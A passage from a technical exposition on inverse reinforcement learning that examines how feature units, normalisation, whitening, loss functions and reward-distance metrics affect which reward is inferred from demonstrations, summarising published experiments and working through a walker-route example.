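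A constant added to a feature doesn't cancel in MWAL without an expert either, because that version maximises the learner's smallest feature total, and the constant can change which total is smallest. In the original units, the learner chose E. Subtracting 0.5 from every shade reading changes E's totals to (1, 3) and B's to (2, 1), so the best mixture becomes one-third E and two-thirds B, although nothing about the streets has changed.

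Syed and Schapire's driving features depend on this kind of choice, because even the slowest car scores as high on speed as a perfectly safe car does on the collision and off-road features. A safety feature therefore always has the smallest total, except that all three features tie when the car is slow and perfectly safe. So the learner never has a reason to accept a collision in order to go faster. If the designer had recorded the three speeds as 0, 1/4 and 1/2 instead of 1/2, 3/4 and 1, a medium-speed car that avoided every collision would have had its smallest total on speed. The learner could then have raised that total by sometimes driving fast and accepting a few collisions. The two ways of recording speed would be equivalent if the learner had an expert to compare against.

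### Neu and Szepesvári's experiments

Neu and Szepesvári tested altered features on 10-by-10 gridworlds, where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a weighted sum of five randomly constructed features, with weights drawn between −1 and 1. The learner usually trained on ten 100-step trajectories from an optimal expert. They measured error as the squared difference between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits.

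They altered the features in two ways. The first multiplied the feature vector by a random invertible matrix with entries between 0 and 1, so the features could still express the true reward. The second added noise of up to half of each feature's largest value, after which the features generally could not express it. They compared Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm with three versions of their gradient method, including one that used RPROP, a standard scheme that adapts the step size for each weight.

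| Features | Natural gradients | RPROP | Plain gradients | Max-margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

They conclude that the transformation makes max-margin perform much worse. The averages support this only modestly, because its error rose by about half, from 0.0473 to 0.0702, but the reported deviation on the original features was 0.1476, much larger than the rise. The comparison between methods is clearer, since max-margin had the highest error in every row even though they scored it by the best policy from its first 100 rounds. Plain gradient descent had the largest relative increase in error, by a factor of more than 20, though its curves show that it slowed down and eventually reached good solutions.

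The experiment also changes more than the units. Switching from metres to feet only rescales a feature, but a random matrix also mixes the features together. Each new feature is therefore a combination of all five old ones, and combinations with only positive coefficients tend to resemble one another.

Neu and Szepesvári's other test problem, sailing a boat across a small lake in changing wind, has true weights of −1, −2, −3, −4, −100,000 and −3, where the −100,000 is for sailing straight into the wind. Natural gradients again matched the expert's choices in more states than max-margin did, averaged over five runs on a 4-by-4 lake. Scale may have contributed to this, though they do not test for it. If those weights are normalised to an L1 norm of 1, a tolerance of 0.01 permits a loss of about 1,000 in the original units, far more than the differences between ordinary headings.

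### Measuring steps by their effect on the policy

Neu and Szepesvári's method converts reward weights into a policy that takes better actions more often, compares that policy with the expert's, and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. With ordinary gradient descent, the adjustment would depend on the features' units. Multiplying feature i by cᵢ multiplies the gradient for its weight by cᵢ, and converting the step back to the original units multiplies it by cᵢ again, for a total factor of cᵢ². The L2 limit produced the same factor because it and gradient descent both measure the size of a change in the weights by its Euclidean length.

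Natural gradients measure the size of a step in the weights by how much it changes the policy. Let H be the matrix of derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to the weights, and let G = HᵀH. For a small change Δ in the weights, ΔᵀGΔ is approximately the squared change in the policy. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of G, so a weight with a strong effect on the policy moves less. Rescaling a feature changes G and the gradient in ways that cancel, so the step is the same when converted back to the original units. With infinitesimal steps, the policy follows the same path in any units, provided it starts from the same reward.

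The invariance doesn't always extend to the reward. If some change in the weights has no effect on the policy, G has no inverse, and Neu and Szepesvári use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which picks the shortest of the equally good steps, measured in the current units. Suppose E and A were the only two routes. The policy would then depend only on 3w₁ + w₂. In the original units, the natural gradient would move the weights along (3, 1), or along (3, 4) if the designer halved the unit of shade. The walker's predicted choices between E and A would improve at the same rate in both cases, but the two rewards would differ on X and Y. With all four routes available, every change in the weights changes the policy, at least slightly, so G has an inverse and the invariance extends to the reward.

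Finite steps also break the invariance. Given the same data and starting reward, an exactly invariant method would have the same error on the original and transformed features, but the table shows errors of 0.0051 and 0.

In a later, related method, a constraint makes the result depend on the features' units again. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) maximises the likelihood of the expert's actions and requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. In this model, the size of the reward determines how consistently the expert picks the best action. Because no weight can exceed 1, halving a feature's values also halves the strongest preference for it that the model can express.

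### Normalising each feature

A common precaution is to put every feature on the same scale before learning. Dividing each feature by its range, the gap between its largest and smallest values, cancels any change of units because the range changes by the same factor as the values.

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) scales its penalty by each feature's range. The method finds the distribution over trajectories closest to a baseline policy's, while matching the expert's total on each feature i to within a tolerance εᵢ proportional to that feature's range. In the equivalent problem over reward weights θ, the tolerances become a penalty of Σ εᵢ|θᵢ|. If a feature's values double, its tolerance doubles and the weight needed for the same reward halves, so the penalty stays the same. The tolerances also shrink in proportion to the inverse square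 root of the number of demonstrations, so the scaling has less influence as data accumulates. In the paper's racetrack experiment, one feature equals 1 in every state, so its range is zero and its weight carries no penalty. This is harmless because every trajectory has the same length, so the feature adds the same reward to each.

Range normalisation removes the choice of units, but the designer must then choose which states or routes to use when calculating the ranges. Among the walker's four routes, shade per step runs from 0 to 1 and quiet from 0.25 to 1, so the ranges are 1 and 0.75. Equal weights on the normalised features, which MWAL starts with, correspond to (3, 4) in the original units, and Y beats X by 20 to 12. If the designer also includes X and Y when calculating the ranges, the range of quiet becomes 1.25, equal weights correspond to (5, 4), and X and Y tie at 20.

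X and Y tie because equal weights on range-normalised features assume that going from the least to the most shade is worth as much as going from the least to the most quiet, and X and Y sit at those extremes. Nothing the walker has done supports that assumption. A single unusual state can also change the answer, because a range depends only on the extremes.

Standardising instead divides each feature by its standard deviation, which is less sensitive to one unusual state. But Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* that standardising depends on the coordinates. It cancels a change in a feature's units, but not a change in which features are recorded. A designer who records shade and the sum of shade and quiet, rather than shade and quiet separately, can express exactly the same rewards but will generally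 get a different one after standardising.

### Penalising the variance of the reward

Whitening removes the correlations between features as well as their differences in scale. Holstege and colleagues study it for linear classifiers trained on a neural network's internal representations, where the max-margin solution favours directions in which the data vary a lot. In their analysis, an L2 limit on whitened features is equivalent to penalising

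wᵀΣw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the original features. This is the variance of w·φ, which in IRL is the variance of the reward. Rescaling multiplies the entry of Σ for features i and j by cᵢcⱼ and divides the two weights by cᵢ and cⱼ, so everything cancels. The same holds for any invertible mixing of the features, and exact duplicates have no effect either, because the penalty depends only on the reward that each state receives.

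Against a single rival, the resulting weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d. The table gives the answers against A, with the spread measured from the discounted totals of the listed routes, counting each route equally.

| Preparation of the features | Routes used | Direction | X | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | (3, 1) | 12 | 5 |
| divide by range | A, B, C, E | (27, 16) | 108 | 80 |
| standardise | A, B, C, E | (3, 2) | 12 | 10 |
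| whiten | A, B, C, E | (18, 19) | 72 | 95 |
| whiten | A, C, E | (3, 1) | 12 | 5 |

The last two rows use the same penalty and are unaffected by changes of units, yet they rank X and Y in opposite orders. They differ only in whether the designer counted route B when measuring the variance. Variance depends on a distribution, and an MDP has no obvious one. Counting all states equally gives places nobody goes as much influence as the busiest street. The walker's own steps can't be used because his features never vary along route E. In this example, both distributions give (1, 1) when A, B and C are all on the list of rivals.

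A singular or nearly singular covariance matrix causes a different problem. If the designer measures the spread over B and C alone, the reward (1, 1) has zero variance, because both routes are worth 5 under it. The penalty then puts no limit on the size of this reward, so its margin over A can also grow without limit. Holstege and colleagues warn that near-singular matrices, which are most likely with many features and few samples, massively inflate directions that carry little information. A standard fix is to add a small constant to the variances, but this is the same as adding an ordinary L2 penalty on the weights, so the result depends on the units again. Holstege and colleagues instead use an estimator that adjusts the variance in each principal direction separately. The principal directions also depend on the units, so this doesn't restore exact invariance either.

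Whitening improved test accuracy in a synthetic classification task with 1,000 training examples. One feature determines the label, and another, with readings five times as large, agrees with it 90% of the time in training but only 50% in the test. A classifier trained without whitening relied heavily on the larger feature, while whitening gave nearly perfect test accuracy as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. The argument for whitening is that misleading features tend to have large variance. This is less clearly true of rewards, since a feature may vary a lot across a map because the designer chose it to describe something that matters. In some earlier work, whitening also made generalisation worse.

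Shivaswamy and Jebara (2010), in *Maximum Relative Margin and Data-Dependent Regularization*, keep the features as they are and change the definition of the margin. They show that stretching one axis of a two-dimensional data set makes a max-margin classifier drift. Its absolute margin grows from 1.24 to 2.08 but falls from 41% to 21% of the spread of the projected data. Their alternative limits that spread while maximising the margin. They argue that preprocessing, such as whitening or scaling each feature to lie between 0 and 1, can fail because the correct transformation is hard to estimate from data.

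For the walker, a relative margin would divide E's margin by the difference in value between the best and worst routes. With A, B and C as rivals, the largest relative margin is 25%, at (1, 1). With A as the only rival, every consistent reward ties at 100%, because E is the best of the four routes and A the worst throughout the wedge. The units no longer affect the result, but in this second case they had determined which reward was chosen.

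A method can also place the condition on the reward instead of the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) assumes an expert who randomises, as Cao and colleagues do. It removes the remaining ambiguity by requiring the average reward of a chosen reference policy to equal a given value in every state. That condition does not depend on the features' units. The designer has to choose the reference policy and its values, but can sometimes get them from data. In a medical problem, for example, the reference could be standard care, with the values taken from patients' recorded outcomes.

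## What comparisons show, and when the choice of reward matters

The walker's apparent preference between X and Y has changed with the norm, the loss, the update rule and the units. To find out how much these conventions matter in practice, an experimenter would vary only one at a time and score the resulting rewards on a new task whose true reward is known. None of the older comparisons below does all of this. They mostly run complete algorithms, which differ in several conventions at once, and they score policies instead of rewards.

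### Training a parser

A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It starts from a symbol for the whole sentence and applies grammar rules, most of which split one phrase into two, until it reaches the words. Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated each partly built parse tree as a state and each rule as an action with its own reward. They used hand-annotated trees for Wall Street Journal sentences as demonstrations, and learned 3,392 weights from sentences of at most 15 words in 20 sections of this corpus. They tested the parsers on a separate section.

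Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that it finds. F1 measures behaviour, but testing on new sentences is harder than repeating the demonstrations, because each sentence is a new decision problem and only the weights carry over.

Three of the methods are closely related, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effects of the loss and the update rule. Setting the loss in maximum margin planning to zero, with no penalty on the weights, gives the perceptron algorithm. Making the perceptron's updates multiplicative, with the signs of the weights fixed in advance, gives MWAL. The table gives F1 on the single test section and in ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. MaxEnt is a probabilistic method, and policy matching is the authors' own gradient method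 from 2007.

| Method | Test section, no penalty | Test section, L2 penalty | Cross-validation, no penalty | Cross-validation, L2 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule frequencies (baseline) | 84.47 | – | 86.12 | – |
| Perceptron | 86.69 | 86.73 | 87.86 | 87.25 |
| MWAL | 86.54 | 87.02 | 87.84 | 86.09 |
| Max-margin | 87.86 | 88.11 | 88.45 | 87.91 |
| MaxEnt | 87.26 | 87.69 | 88.28 | 88.16 |
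| Policy matching | 88.03 | 88.58 | 88.26 | 88.46 |

Without a penalty, adding the loss raised F1 by 1.17 points on the test section and by 0.59 in cross-validation. Switching from additive to multiplicative updates changed F1 by 0.15 and 0.02 respectively. In cross-validation, only the difference from adding the loss was statistically significant. When trained on only one section, the perceptron fitted its training sentences slightly better than max-margin did (96.57 against 96.25) but did worse on new ones (69.73 against 70.94), so the loss seems to have helped generalisation.

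These effects depend on how the step size shrinks. Across four step-size rules, the loss improved results on the test section by 0.33 to 2.29 points. MWAL beat the perceptron under two of the rules and lost to it under the other two.

The results with the L2 penalty show that small tests can mislead. The penalty raised the score of all five methods on the test section, but in cross-validation it lowered the score of every method except policy matching. Neu and Szepesvári draw a similar lesson from comparing policy matching with MaxEnt, because a clear gap on the test section became insignificant in cross-validation. They mention an L1 penalty as an alternative but did not try it, so the study does not compare norms.

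Their loss also differs from the one Ratliff and colleagues suggest. During training, it lowers each rule's reward in proportion to how often the demonstrated tree uses that rule. In the notation of the routes, this requires a margin proportional to μE·d over each rival. For the walker, the margins over A, B and C are in the ratio 12 to 3 to 3, and weights proportional to his totals, (3, 3), meet them exactly. By the earlier argument about hard margins, maximum margin planning with a negligible L2 penalty then returns (1, 1). A loss of this kind therefore favours weighting each feature in proportion to how much of it the expert collects.

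The projection algorithm scored 76.81 on the test section, below the baseline's 84.47, and was also below the baseline on the training data. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers a mixture of policies, but a parser has to return one tree per sentence, so Neu and Szepesvári dropped the mixture and kept the weights that did best on a validation section. The guarantee does not cover those weights alone.

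### Sailing and driving

In 2012, Ratia and colleagues compared their maximum likelihood method with policy matching and MWAL, changing the whole algorithm each time. They scored each learned policy by its return under the true reward and by how often it chose the expert's action. Each method needs either the derivative of the action values or the feature expectations, and the researchers tried three ways of computing these. The sailing results are averages over ten runs, each with 5,120 expert trajectories. The expert's return was −11.76.

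| Method | Full calculation | Policy held fixed | One step only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 (93.87%) | −11.76 (93.91%) | −11.76 (94.53%) |
| Policy matching | −1,630 (90.90%) | −2,035 (91.15%) | −416 (93.91%) |
| MWAL | −15,440 (83.87%) | −395 (85.43%) | −16,814 (86.29%) |

The percentages measure agreement with the expert's actions. Two entries both agree 93.91% of the time, but have returns of −11.76 and −416. Most of the lost reward came from a few wrong actions that took the boat into the wind, which has a weight of −100,000. A method can therefore copy nearly all of an expert's choices and still get a low return under the expert's own reward.

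MWAL's result improved greatly when Ratia and colleagues replaced the full calculation with an approximation. They call this surprising and do not explain it, so the table is weak evidence about multiplicative updates themselves. On two gridworlds, all three methods came close to the expert with the full calculation.

They designed those gridworlds, one with a narrow passage and the other with winding paths, because preliminary tests showed that randomly drawn rewards hid the differences between algorithms. When a reward has little structure, an algorithm can score well just by finding the goal. Abbeel and Ng also drew their gridworld rewards at random, which limits what their results can show.

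A web page accompanying *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares that paper's method, FIRL, with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning and MMPBoost on a simulated highway. The results for a "lawful" driver, who avoids speeding in the right lane, are as follows:

| Policy | Actions mispredicted | Distance in feature expectations | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
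| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

The algorithms ranked in the same order on the first two measures when the expert was an "outlaw" driver, who avoids speeding only near police cars. These are again scores for policies, and the algorithms differ in their features as well as their objectives. FIRL can discard the highway's many irrelevant features, but linear maximum margin planning cannot. The speed-based version of MMPBoost matched the expert's average speed exactly, but in videos it sometimes sped in the right lane.

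Abbeel and Ng's algorithm should match the expert's feature expectations on the road where it trained, but in this test it barely beat random driving. The videos show the policies on a stretch of highway not used in training. If the table's results come from that stretch too, they don't contradict the theory, which covers only the training environment.

### A sparsity penalty switched on and off

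Piot and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by running their action classifier, RCAL, with and without its L1-style penalty on the implied reward. They measured how far each policy's value fell short of the expert's, so this is also a test of policies.

On a simulated highway, RCAL did better than the version without the penalty when both learned from five expert trajectories, with results averaged over 100 data sets. Adding 100 short trajectories of random driving widened the gap. The pattern was the same on Garnets, which are randomly generated MDPs. In these Garnets, transitions led to nearby states and only a tenth of the states had a reward. RCAL had a slight lead with expert data alone and a large one with the random trajectories added.

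The penalty in this experiment favours small implied rewards. It is also the only part of the objective that uses the random trajectories, since the plain classifier learns from expert actions alone. The larger lead may therefore come from the extra information those trajectories give about the dynamics. An L2 penalty on the same quantity would use that information too, but Piot and colleagues did not test one. Their test problems also had sparse rewards, as the penalty assumes.

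RCAL also beat two IRL methods when only expert data were available, but those methods had to pass their rewards to a separate planner, which failed to converge on so little data. With the random trajectories added, one of them did about as well as RCAL on the highway, so the earlier failure shows little about the quality of the rewards.

### Repeating a task or reusing a reward

If an agent only has to repeat a task in the environment where the expert demonstrated it, it matters little which consistent reward it uses. Abbeel and Ng's bound requires only that feature expectations match. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that if their model of the expert is correct, any policy that is optimal in the original environment under the reward they select is also optimal there under the true reward.

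The choice of reward matters because people learn rewards partly to use them in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Ratia and colleagues note that a reward is more compact than a policy, extends to states that nobody demonstrated, and is more robust to changes in the environment. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of demonstrations collected in a simulator for a robot that will work in the real world, where copying the expert's actions may fail. They also cite several empirical studies in which an arbitrarily chosen reward, though consistent with the demonstrations, generalised badly.

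The sailing scores reflect how well each method fits the demonstrations. Any reward strictly inside the consistent set would have led the planner to the expert's policy and a return of −11.76. The methods that lost thousands of points had not found such a reward, so their scores are not evidence that the choice among fitting rewards matters in the original environment.

In the parsing study, none of the trained parsers reproduced all the training trees, so the conventions there determined which mistakes were accepted. The choice of loss made a modest difference to how well the weights worked on new sentences, but those sentences came from the same newspaper as the training sentences. The choice could matter more under a larger change of environment.

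Language models are in a similar situation because each new prompt is a new decision problem. Joshi and colleagues use their weighted candidates only to choose answers, so any weighting that leads to correct answers is good enough. A developer who infers a reward from one model's answers to train another model also needs the reward to rank unfamiliar answers well, because training may produce answers unlike any in the data. The margins between observed answers don't determine how the reward ranks those new answers.

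The clearest evidence about transfer comes from studies that vary how much the learner observes. In Larian and colleagues' gridworlds, how well the reward transferred depended on which environments the learner had seen. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets a learner choose the dynamics under which it observes the expert, then tests the recovered reward on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. Two criteria, based on the log-determinant and the trace of a matrix, gave the best transfer, while criteria that fixed the choices in advance generally did worse.

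When the available dynamics were evenly spread, all the criteria performed about equally well during training. On more varied sets, choosing actively from the first round worked best, and taking the dynamics in turn ended with a worst-case loss about three times as large. Both studies support the view that consistent rewards can lead to different behaviour in new environments. They also suggest that observing the expert in a well-chosen second environment, where possible, is better than relying on a norm to choose the reward.

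### The distance between two rewards

An experimenter who knows the true reward can score an inferred reward against it directly. Comparing the weights entry by entry is misleading because their scale is arbitrary. EPIC, a distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues in 2020, first removes differences that cannot affect the best policy, such as an added constant. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the adjusted rewards differ only by a positive scale factor and 1 when they are opposites.

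Suppose the walker's true weights are (5, 3). The candidate weights (1, 1) fit his behaviour, but (3, 1) do not, because they give B a higher value than E. For simplicity, the distances below use the correlation between the values of the routes, counting each route equally.

| Inferred weights | Distance, original four routes | Distance, all six routes | Loss on the original routes | Loss on X and Y |
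| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0 out of 24 | 5 out of 20 |
| (3, 1) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1 out of 24 | 0 out of 20 |

The inconsistent reward is closer to the true reward on both counts. A walker who follows it does slightly worse on the original routes but chooses correctly between X and Y, while one who follows the consistent reward does better on the original routes but makes the wrong choice between X and Y. A reward can therefore explain the demonstrations better than another and still resemble the true reward less, so an experiment that reports only how well rewards do on one of these can rank two methods in the wrong order for its readers' purposes.

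The distance also depends on where the experimenter measures it. Over X and Y alone, (1, 1) is at the maximum distance of 1 from the truth and (3, 1) is at 0. STARC's metrics instead standardise each reward using the environment's dynamics. They bound the worst-case loss in both directions, so a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and a large one means a large loss is possible. These bounds apply only to the dynamics used in the calculation, so someone who plans to reuse a reward under different dynamics would have to measure the distance under those too.

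### Rules for choosing one reward

*Offline Inverse RL* (2024) describes recent work that postpones the choice of reward by estimating the whole set of consistent rewards. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) replace the yes-or-no test of consistency with a score that measures how far the expert falls short of optimal under a given reward. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, the walker's shortfall is 0 under (1, 1) and 0.25 under (3, 1). The opponent in Syed and Schapire's game minimises the same quantity. The score helps with imperfect experts, but it cannot distinguish between rewards that all fit perfectly.

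Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods for choosing a planner's actions by the loss each is meant to keep small. Some methods pick any consistent reward, which works well only by luck. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the consistent rewards, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli favour methods that minimise the average loss.

Suppose the walker's weights sum to 1 and the weight on shade is equally likely to be anywhere in the consistent range, from 1/3 to 2/3. Choosing X loses 0.67 on average and choosing Y loses 0.17, so Y is best under the average criterion. Under the worst-case criterion, it is best to choose X a third of the time and Y the rest. The expected loss is then never more than 0.67, whereas always choosing Y can lose 1. An arbitrary consistent reward could lead to either route.

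The average criterion selects the policy with the smallest average loss. Because value is linear in the reward, this is also the policy that does best under the average reward, called the centroid. A planner therefore needs only the centroid, which is (0.5, 0.5) for the walker.

The centroid still depends on which rewards the designer averages over. If the designer gives equal weight to every reward in the square where each entry lies between −1 and 1, route B is best under 34% of the rewards, A under 28%, C under 25% and E under 12.5%. Lazzati and Metelli object to this common choice because it assumes in advance that the expert is more likely to demonstrate some policies than others. They replace the limit on the reward's entries with limits on the values and advantages the reward produces, where an advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than following the policy. Each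 deterministic policy is then optimal under an equal share of the rewards in the original environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

The centroid depends on the shape of the limit inside E's wedge and on the units, so equal shares alone do not determine it. Once the observer has seen the walker take E, only the rewards inside that wedge count, and multiplying the weight on all of them by the same factor leaves their average unchanged. If the designer doubles the shade readings and averages over the same square in the new units, the centroid converted back to the original units points along (5, 4), under which X and Y tie.

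Lazzati and Metelli work out their centroid exactly for rewards with a separate number for each state and action. If the expert always acts optimally, the centroid gives, up to scale, 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. Their estimator gives every action in an unvisited state the same reward, one divided by the number of actions. If the expert randomises as maximum entropy methods assume, the reward for an action is the logarithm of its probability. An observer can estimate these rewards from demonstrations, without a model of the environment.

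Small simulations on 10-by-10 grids were meant to illustrate the method's behaviour. The new environment had the same cells, but each arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. In one case, the expert had moved right a few steps and stopped. Planning with the centroid tended to repeat the expert's actions, which now moved the agent left. That is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but an expert who wanted to reach a cell on the right would want the opposite action.

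The centroid repeats actions because its reward treats every state and action as separate, with no features to connect an action to its result. For the same reason, a reward of 1 for E and 0 for A, B and C gives no basis for choosing between X and Y. The weights on shade and quiet can rank new routes only because the designer assumed the walker cares about shade and quiet wherever he finds them.

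The same two researchers' method in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (since retitled *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2025) can choose a reward that doesn't fit the demonstrations. A third new route, Z, with totals (1.4, 3.1), shows why that can help. Suppose the walker has to commit to X, Y or Z. If his weights are consistent and sum to 1, the most he can lose is 2 with X, 1 with Y and 0.8 with Z, so Z is the safest choice. But no consistent reward ranks Z first, because a mixture of X and Y has as much shade and more quiet, so at least one of them always beats Z. A designer whose planner accepts only a reward can still make it choose Z by supplying (−5, −4), under which Z scores −19.4 and the other two score −20. Under those weights, E is the worst of the original four routes.
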